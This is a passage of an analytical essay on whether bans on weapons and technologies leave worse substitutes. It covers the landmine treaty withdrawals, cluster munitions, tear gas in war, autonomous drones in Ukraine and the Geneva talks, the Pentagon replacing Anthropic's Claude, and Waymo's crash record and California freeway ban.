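Even if the treaty was responsible for all 2,077 casualties from improvised mines in 2024, it backfired that year only if it prevented fewer casualties than that from factory-made mines. Members had destroyed 55 million mines, so the treaty would have prevented as many casualties as it caused if about one in 26,500 of those mines would otherwise have killed or injured somebody in 2024. Many would have stayed in storage, and nobody knows how many would have been used. But the treaty seems unlikely to have backfired, since mines from the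 remaining producers and from earlier wars still caused 1,540 casualties.

### The European withdrawals

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Their withdrawals, the first from the treaty, took effect between December 27, 2025 and February 20, 2026. Lebanon has joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members.

All five countries had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. Their governments said Russia had made the region more dangerous, but they did not say the ban had left them without an essential weapon. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare in a more versatile way.

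The armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia had recently seen little need to leave the landmine treaty. Finland's military said in 2022 that antipersonnel mines were not a critical capability. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". He added that mines do little against armoured units and that soldiers would have to watch a minefield around the clock. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to withdraw, but its defence minister recommended withdrawal three months later.

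So either the military situation changed quickly or the decision was partly political. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and by late 2024 Russia was often attacking with small groups on foot, which antipersonnel mines stop more effectively than they stop tanks. But Estonia's commander knew this when he advised against leaving the treaty. Governments may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would use any available means of defence.

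If the generals were right, the ban had already pushed these armies toward better substitutes, mainly artillery and other weapons that a soldier aims. The ministers, however, thought those substitutes were not good enough against a large invasion. Abandoning the ban allows these armies to return to the older weapon, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they plan to produce mines.

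Ukraine can't legally withdraw from the landmine treaty while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the rules don't allow either. The drafters barred wartime withdrawal because they expected governments to want mines most during a war, but they gave other members little power to enforce the rule.

### Cluster munitions and unexploded bomblets

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters many small bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value cluster munitions for attacking spread-out troops and vehicles. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines until somebody disturbs them. The United Nations estimated that Israel fired up to four million bomblets into southern Lebanon during the 2006 war, and that hundreds of thousands did not explode.

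That war helped persuade governments to negotiate the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons. But the convention does not cover munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can destroy itself and switch itself off electronically. German industry makes one such artillery shell, and French and Swedish companies jointly make another. Each shell releases two bomblets that search for armoured vehicles. Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, the convention deliberately allows a more precise version of the weapon.

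The United States did not join the cluster munitions treaty and set its own limit instead. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. Almost none of the existing stock met that standard, so the army needed replacements within ten years.

The US army found a substitute for its cluster rockets. The earlier guided rocket carried 404 bomblets. The new one has a single warhead that bursts above the target and throws out about 182,000 small pieces of tungsten. If that warhead fails, it leaves one unexploded object, while the older rocket would leave about 20 at a bomblet failure rate of 5 percent. The tungsten pieces can't pierce heavy armour as bomblets could, but they work well against troops, trucks and radar. The United States has supplied these rockets to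 Ukraine since 2022. The 2008 limit was a major reason the army developed the new warhead, so this is a fairly clear case of a restriction that produced a safer and more modern substitute.

The army, however, had no replacement for its cluster artillery shells ready in large numbers as the deadline approached. In November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline and let commanders keep using the old stock until there were enough improved weapons, with no end date. In his order, he called cluster munitions legitimate weapons with clear military value.

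Ukraine began using those old shells in 2023. It was firing several thousand ordinary shells a day, while American factories were making roughly 24,000 a month. In July President Biden agreed to send the cluster shells to cover the gap until production caught up. American law barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, so Biden waived the rule.

The Pentagon said no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets in the cluster shells it was sending Ukraine would fail to explode, but earlier tests of some older American types had found failure rates of 14 percent or more. A common type of shell holds 72 bomblets, so it would leave an average of 1.7 unexploded at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. An ordinary shell leaves at most one unexploded munition. Ukraine promised not to fire the cluster shells into cities and to record where it used them, which should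 make clearance easier.

Ukraine might need several ordinary shells to do the work of one cluster shell, so comparing single shells slightly overstates the difference. Ukraine also had few ordinary shells left, and American officials argued that losing more territory to Russia would harm civilians more than the bomblets would. The Pentagon said Russia was already using cluster munitions with higher failure rates. These are reasons to accept a worse weapon, but they don't show that the bomblets are safe.

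Ordinary shells ran short because Western countries had let production shrink after the Cold War and few had expected such a long artillery war, not because of the 2008 limit. The limit mattered indirectly, because it restricted future use without requiring anyone to destroy old cluster shells, so a large stock remained when Ukraine ran short. By the end of 2023, members of the convention had destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing about 179 million bomblets. They can't go back to those weapons even in an emergency, which protects civilians but leaves their armies with less to fire if a war lasts longer than expected. A country can still leave the convention and buy new ones, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first to withdraw.

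### Tear gas on the battlefield

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, prohibits tear gas and other riot-control agents as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement, and police forces around the world use tear gas on crowds. The convention defines a riot-control agent as a chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people and whose effects soon disappear.

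Critics find it perverse that soldiers may shoot an enemy but may not use tear gas on him. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made this objection to Congress in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. He complained that the rules often allowed American troops to kill someone but not to use a non-lethal agent, and described fighters hiding in caves among women and children. By this argument, the restriction leaves soldiers with bullets and explosives, which are older and far more harmful substitutes.

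The United States has tried to preserve exceptions for such cases. A 1975 order by President Ford allows the use of riot-control agents in war to save lives in defensive situations, such as rescuing a downed pilot, controlling rioting prisoners or dealing with attackers who use civilians as a shield. American officials maintain that the order is consistent with the convention, but many other governments and lawyers doubt that all of its exceptions are. The exception for prisoners of war is the easiest to defend, because keeping order in a camp looks more like policing than fighting.

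Soldiers have often used tear gas to make lethal force more effective, whereas the objection assumes they would use it instead of lethal force. American officials first defended the use of tear gas in Vietnam as a way to spare civilians. American forces went on to use thousands of tonnes, much of it to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels and into the open, where guns and bombs could reach them. Russian forces have done something similar in Ukraine by dropping tear gas grenades into trenches from drones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, found CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine collected near the front.

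In these cases tear gas and bullets work together, so the substitution formula does not apply in its usual form. Taking away the gas does not add shootings one for one and may even reduce them, because soldiers who can stay under cover are harder to kill. Rumsfeld's cave example is different, since the gas might allow soldiers to capture people they would otherwise bomb. The main question in the dispute is how often cases like the cave arise, and no army has published figures that would settle it. Supporters mostly describe rescues and sieges, but most of the documented large-scale uses were attacks.

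The ban on tear gas in war is also meant to prevent escalation. Troops who see a gas cloud coming can't test it before responding, so they may assume it is nerve gas and retaliate with their own. In the First World War, France used tear gas in 1914, and both sides were using far deadlier gases within a year or so. Iraq used tear gas against Iranian attacks in 1982 before it moved on to mustard gas and nerve agents. These cases don't prove that tear gas caused the escalation, since armies desperate enough to use one chemical might have used the others anyway. But an army that trains with gas shells and keeps them at the front has already solved some of the practical problems of chemical warfare.

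An exception for non-lethal chemicals could also spread to much more dangerous ones. In 2002 Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theatre, and Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl to put everyone to sleep. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the drugs or the lack of quick medical care, and the soldiers shot the unconscious militants. Russia treated this as law enforcement, which the convention permits. In 2021 the convention's members decided that spraying such drugs is not legitimate law enforcement, which closed at least part of this gap by extending the restriction to the likely substitute.

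### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

The obvious way to measure a treaty's effect is to compare countries that joined with countries that did not. ICBL-CMC found new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, which are not members. Ukraine's army was the only member's army it found beyond doubt to have used mines. Thailand accuses Cambodia, also a member, of laying mines on their border, which Cambodia denies. The small number of cases among members looks like strong evidence that the ban works.

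But countries choose whether to join, and a weapon is easiest to give up for those with the least use for it. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea have told the United Nations that they support the Mine Ban Treaty's humanitarian aims but can't join because of their security needs. If those needs make them more likely to lay mines, they would do so more often than members even if the treaty had no effect. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because a government may join just after a war ends, when it was going to stop using mines anyway, and casualties would then fall even without the treaty.

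The error could also run in the other direction, because treaties can influence countries that stay outside them. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and kept to that for over 30 years. It set its cluster munition limit weeks after other countries had agreed on a ban. Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that the treaties did not affect, and there may not be one. If outsiders changed their behaviour partly because of the treaties, comparing them with members makes the treaties look weaker than they are.

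Substitution is harder still to measure. Governments rarely publish what their forces would have fired if a banned weapon had been available. They also have reasons to exaggerate the military gap a ban leaves when they want to leave a treaty, and to play it down when they want to stay. Baltic and Finnish statements made only a few years apart did both. Researchers can now see whether mine use rises in the five countries that left, but those countries left because they feared a Russian attack, and if one came, they might have broken the treaty even if they had stayed in it, as Ukraine did.

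## Whether a ban on autonomous weapons would leave less precise ones

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Opponents of a ban argue that it would leave armies with weapons that kill more civilians. No treaty bans autonomous weapons yet, so nobody can observe what armies would use instead. The best evidence so far, from the war in Ukraine, suggests that most armies would fall back on drones that people steer or aim, which need not be much less precise.

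A supplier has also tried to restrict military AI. In 2026 the US military gave up the AI model Claude because its maker, Anthropic, would not allow two uses. The military switched to other companies' models, and nobody has published evidence that they are worse.

### The argument from precision

In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, published in The New Republic in 2013, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban meant to protect lives "may be counterproductive". They reasoned that soldiers misread what they see and get frightened, angry and tired, so a machine might choose targets more precisely and fire with more restraint, at least in some situations. They didn't claim to know how large the gain would be, but they thought it wrong to stop research before anyone had found out.

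They also doubted that a ban would work. The governments most likely to abuse autonomous weapons would ignore it, and because weapons become automatic step by step, a treaty would have no obvious place to draw the line.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at the US Military Academy, later described the expected benefits of autonomous weapons in more detail in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. Drones that share images could check a target again during the attack and break off if their sensors detected civilians. A weapon that gets close to its target also needs less explosive, so it does less damage to the surrounding area.

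The argument holds only if autonomous weapons are more precise than the alternatives, armies that can't have them turn to something cruder, and greater precision reduces the total harm to civilians.

### How well drones guide themselves

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The usual defence is to jam the radio link between pilot and drone. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 percent of these drones, while new pilots may hit with as few as 10 percent.

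Ukraine has since fitted drones with small computers that can steer the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone heading toward it even if the link fails. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, an army needs an average of 1/0.15 = 6.7 drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs 1.3. The number of armed drones that miss therefore drops from almost six for every hit to about one for every three hits.

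The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to praise their products. But armies have since adopted the technology widely, which suggests that it works. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones began getting this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that larger, longer-range drones followed in 2026.

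A drone that reaches its target more often is not necessarily better at avoiding civilians. CSIS notes that "striking precision is not very high", because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact point. The success rates also don't show how often the target was the wrong one. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to a vehicle and then veered toward a pile of debris.

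More importantly, a person still chooses the target in nearly all of these attacks. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer who works on drones for Ukraine's National Guard described what exists now as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering toward it. Ukraine therefore provides good evidence that software steers better than a pilot whose signal is being jammed, but very little evidence that it chooses targets better, which Anderson and Waxman's argument also requires.

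Some systems can recognise targets by themselves. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, that can identify up to 64 types of military target. But a tank has a distinctive shape, while it is harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. The software also has to run on small, cheap chips, because most of these drones fly only once. The best AI models may be much better at such distinctions, but they are far too large for these chips.

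### What armies would use instead

In Ukraine, piloted drones largely took over from artillery before autonomous ones were common. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 percent by 2025. Ukraine's army began buying drones with AI guidance in 2024, but it ordered only 10,000, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones that the country built that year. Almost all the others needed a pilot throughout the flight. A shortage of shells contributed to the shift from artillery to drones, and an army with plenty of shells might choose differently.

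Jamming is the main weakness of piloted drones, but autonomy isn't the only way round it. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian versions fly 10 to 25 kilometres, and by some accounts up to 65. The cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to fly. In return, the pilot sees the target until the moment of impact and can turn away if a child appears. Compared with an autonomous weapon, this substitute is easier to control and may be just as precise. (Armies have steered anti-tank missiles by wire since the 1950s, so the idea is old even if the drones are new.)

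Guided shells are a less reliable substitute. A soldier enters the target's coordinates, and the shell steers itself by satellite signals, which Russia also jams. Ukrainian experts told Kostiuk and colleagues that the accuracy of one American type, Excalibur, dropped from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. If a ban pushed an army from self-guided drones to satellite-guided shells, the army would lose most of its precision against an opponent that could jam the signals.

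Unguided artillery is less precise than drones. At long range, an ordinary shell can land a hundred metres or more from its target, so gunners fire many, and each carries far more explosive than a small drone. An army that lost all its drones would rely heavily on artillery, but a ban on autonomous weapons would leave it with piloted drones. Landmines, which go off whether a soldier or a child steps on them, would be the worst substitute, but they mainly block ground and could do only a few of the things drones do.

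The result would depend as much on the wording of a ban as on the state of the technology. Under the definition at the start of this section, a drone is not autonomous if a person picks the target and software only steers toward it. A ban that used this definition would preserve most of the improvement in Ukraine's success rates. But armies could no longer attack with a drone whose link failed before a person picked a target, or attack more targets than their people could pick.

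A ban would also make it harder to defend against attacks too fast for human reactions. Anderson and Waxman point out that some warships already have near-autonomous guns and missiles for this purpose, and that without them a ship would be helpless against a swarm of small missiles. No human-controlled weapon can replace these systems, but they target incoming missiles, usually far from civilians, so a treaty could exempt them at little risk.

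### Does precision save civilians?

Even if autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians per strike, they may harm more in total if armies strike more often. If a ban led armies to use weapons that harmed twice as many civilians per strike, it would increase total civilian harm only if they still carried out more than half as many strikes as they would have with autonomous weapons. The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on how many strikes happen only because autonomy makes them easy.

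Autonomy probably does lead to more strikes. CSIS reports that self-guidance makes each successful attack cheaper and that soldiers can learn to use it in between 30 minutes and a day. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The CSIS success rates imply a smaller increase. Two million piloted drones with a 15 percent success rate would make 300,000 hits. If half of them had AI guidance and succeeded 75 percent of the time, while the rest stayed at 15 percent, they would make 900,000 hits, or three times as many. Even with only a threefold rise in hits, a weapon that harmed a third as many civilians per hit would harm just as many in total.

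Some of the new strikes don't replace strikes by older weapons. Axe reports that since spring 2026 Ukraine's longer-range drones have relentlessly attacked supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable can't reach most of that area, and Ukraine has few missiles to spare for trucks. Without autonomous guidance, many of these attacks wouldn't happen, and any civilians on the same roads would be safer.

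More precise strikes can also reduce other kinds of fire. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit told CEPA, a think tank, that Russian artillery fire fell once Ukrainian forces could hit the trucks and crews that supplied it, 30 to 40 kilometres behind the front. If so, the drones spared some civilians near the front from shelling. However, this is one unit's account of its own success, and it includes no figures for civilian casualties.

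Precision also does not protect people in a building that the attacker has wrongly identified. On February 28, 2026, at the start of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran. According to Just Security, at least 165 children, teachers and parents died, and a preliminary American inquiry blamed a targeting error caused by out-of-date intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check the intelligence again. Tomahawks are very accurate, and a less accurate weapon might have missed the school.

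There have been other cases like Minab. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five strikes by the American-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from poor or outdated intelligence. The coalition relied heavily on guided bombs, and more accurate ones would not have saved people it had mistaken for fighters.

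Nasu and Korpela could reply that a missile able to recognise a playground might have turned away from the school in Minab. A weapon that a person aims from a distance would lack this real benefit. But the missile would have to override the coordinates its operators had entered, and none of the evidence from Ukraine concerns that ability. A machine that chose its targets from the same outdated list would have struck the same building. Neither army in Ukraine publishes civilian casualties per strike for piloted and self-guided drones, so the effect of precision on total harm is unknown.

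### Judgment, spread and responsibility

In *Making the Case* (2016), the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Harvard answered arguments for autonomous weapons by saying that the laws of war require judgment a programmer can't write down in advance. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, may require interpreting a gesture or a tone of voice. The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. What counts as excessive depends on what a reasonable commander would decide at the time, in circumstances the designers may not have imagined.

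In 2016, Human Rights Watch thought it was not credible to assume that engineers would stop machines from misreading gestures. AI has improved so much since then that this prediction now looks too confident. The objection is stronger when applied to the cheap chips on real drones than to what AI might eventually do. But Anderson and Waxman compare machines with actual soldiers, who also misread gestures, rather than with an ideal commander. A fair test would count the mistakes each makes in the same situations, but nobody seems to have done this publicly.

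Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that armies could limit their use to places where few civilians live, such as in deserts or under the sea. Human Rights Watch replies that armies rarely keep to such limits once they own a weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe using them against lone targets in an empty desert, but armies fired them into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This weakens the precision argument, because a weapon that is safer than artillery in a desert may be more dangerous than a piloted drone in a town.

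The other main objection is that nobody could be held responsible for an unlawful killing. A machine can't have criminal intent, and a commander who didn't order the attack and couldn't have foreseen it would probably escape conviction. Victims would find it hard to sue, since American law largely protects the government and its weapons suppliers from such claims. Nasu and Korpela disagree, arguing that the state remains responsible because people decide whether to arm a system, what to arm it with and where to send it.

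Even when people choose the target, no one may accept responsibility. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the Minab strike, the US government had not directly accepted blame or released the findings of its investigation. Journalists could still ask who had received the warnings and who had ignored them, but there might have been no such person to look for if a machine had chosen the school.

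### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Human Rights Watch wants a complete ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over each attack. Many governments prefer to ban the most worrying systems and set conditions for the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) proposes a version of this approach that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles. Armies would have to limit where and for how long they used them, keep them away from civilians and be able to switch them off.

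A complete ban would leave armies with piloted drones, fibre-optic drones and probably drones that steer themselves to a target a person has picked. It could leave ships without an adequate defence, unless the treaty counted a sailor's supervision of the guns as meaningful control. The Red Cross proposal would avoid that problem and allow autonomous weapons against armoured vehicles, which are the easiest targets to recognise. It would ban their use against soldiers, where their precision is least certain, because most of the danger to civilians comes from machines that mistake them for soldiers. Armies could still attack soldiers with piloted drones, rifles and artillery.

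The treaty on cluster munitions sets a precedent for such a division by exempting shells whose few bomblets search for armoured vehicles. But a drone allowed to attack only trucks could be made to attack people with little more than new software. An inspector could count the bomblets in a shell, but would learn little from looking at a drone about what it is programmed to attack.

The weakest kind of rule would only repeat the existing ban in the laws of war on weapons that armies can't aim at military targets. It would give armies little reason to switch to other weapons, but it would also do very little for civilians.

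### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In October 2026, seven countries suggested that members negotiate for 25 days and complete a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiating for 15 days in each of the next two years and completing a draft by 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted fewer countries ready to support a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

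The members met in Geneva from November 16 and agreed on November 21 to start developing rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to those two countries' opposition. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have left open whether it will be binding.

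A group of willing countries could write their own treaty, as happened with landmines, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join. Members would then have to consider fighting an opponent that had them. The same concern led five European countries to leave the landmine treaty.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks. Officers used it to search and analyse intelligence, including through Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and analysis platform. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Defense Department insisted on being free to use the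 model for "all lawful purposes".

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract and was negotiating terms with three other AI companies. Around the beginning of March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. Anthropic had refused to allow two uses of Claude, and Hegseth's order required the military to give up the rest as well. The government's ban therefore caused most of the switching that followed, though Anthropic's refusal prompted the ban.

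At first, some users went back to older, slower methods. An official told Air Force Times (2026) that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a job they had previously given to Claude. Programmers lost Claude Code, which many of them used to write software. A contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed switching from Claude because they expected the two sides to settle.

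These complaints came within weeks of the order, from people who had just lost a tool they liked. In early March the department began having 25 heavy AI users from five commands around the world try models from OpenAI and Google. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that the testers resisted less than officials had expected, but the department released no scores or rankings. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals also began calling smaller defence AI firms.

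By September other companies' models had largely replaced Claude at the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Claude, including everything on Maven. He said Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report citing the BBC, says the department had stopped using Claude by early October, about two months later than planned.

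Michael had an obvious interest in saying that the change had gone well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the systems, where staff couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to their email. Claude might have been just as slow there, so the comparison doesn't establish that the substitute is worse. The opinions on both sides come from a few people with reasons to hold them, and the models changed between March and September. The evidence shows a disruptive transition and a temporary return to manual work, but it doesn't show that the military ended up with worse AI.

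Michael also argued that depending on a single model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake because another company might take the lead at any time. If he was right, the dispute pushed the department into a change it should have made anyway.

People who share Anthropic's concerns would judge the substitutes by what their suppliers forbid. The department had demanded freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose, so the substitutes probably come with looser conditions. If another supplier allows the two uses that Anthropic refused, Anthropic's restriction only kept its own model out of them. The restriction is also unlikely to have affected the precision of drones, since they steer with small image-recognition programs rather than a large language model like Claude.

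The courts have disagreed about the order. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the department could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under a different law (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

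## What replaces driverless cars when they are kept off the road

When a city loses its driverless taxis, many passengers go back to human-driven cars. This older substitute has been in use for over a century, and police reports and mileage counts show how often it crashes, so researchers know far more about the harm it does than about the harm done by piloted drones or home-made mines. On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, so banning them there would probably lead to more injuries. On freeways, where California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026, nobody yet knows which is safer.

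### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, gave the first full statement of the argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared two policies. One lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In outline, the number of deaths in a year is

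total miles × [(1 − a) × h + a × d]

where a is the share of miles that driverless cars drive, h is deaths per mile with human drivers and d is deaths per mile with driverless cars. The two policies lead to different values of a and d in each year.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing driverless cars in 2020 with waiting until 2040. If cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and drive 80 percent of all miles by 2060, they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If sales start in 2040 with nearly perfect cars, buyers adopt them faster, and they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years instead of 40. But they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. The early cars' flaws matter little in this example because few people own one while it is only slightly safer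 than a human driver.

Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve largely by driving on real roads, so that wider use makes them safer sooner. They ran 500 scenarios with different rates of learning and adoption. Allowing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more in the long term. At best the two policies came out about equal, which required the cars to improve quickly without widespread use. Kalra and Groves thought that implausible. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

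Waymo's history is closer to the case RAND's researchers thought implausible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. A rule that required cars to be 75 percent safer might therefore have delayed Waymo very little. But RAND's model counts deaths, which were too rare to measure over that distance. A regulator would also have had to allow those 7.1 million miles before anyone could see the result.

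### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the total distance. The reduction ranged from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco.

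To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers take the crashes police recorded in the same counties, keep only those involving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and divide by the miles such vehicles drove. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. A crash counts if anyone is hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who is at fault.

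Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes, because US officials estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be roughly 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that set off an airbag and still finds a reduction of 82 percent, so the correction doesn't explain much of the result.

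The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

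A passenger who gives up a Waymo may well get into a new car with automatic braking, which is a safer substitute than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving the newest cars.

According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile on these streets. By the break-even formula, banning the service there would increase injury crashes if more than about 18 percent of its miles moved to human-driven cars. The true share is probably much higher, since Waymo competes directly with human taxi drivers. A driverless mile that replaces no human driving adds some risk, so the service would increase crashes if fewer than 18 percent of its miles replaced human-driven ones. This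 could happen even if total driving rose only slightly, so Waymo is wrong to argue that its service could increase crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80 percent.

None of these comparisons measures deaths separately. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) said his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. After at least 13 such incidents, Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the fault (ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*). It resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on July 29 and later in other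 cities.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from driverless operation and testing on freeways from November 11 until it shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then decided to pause freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

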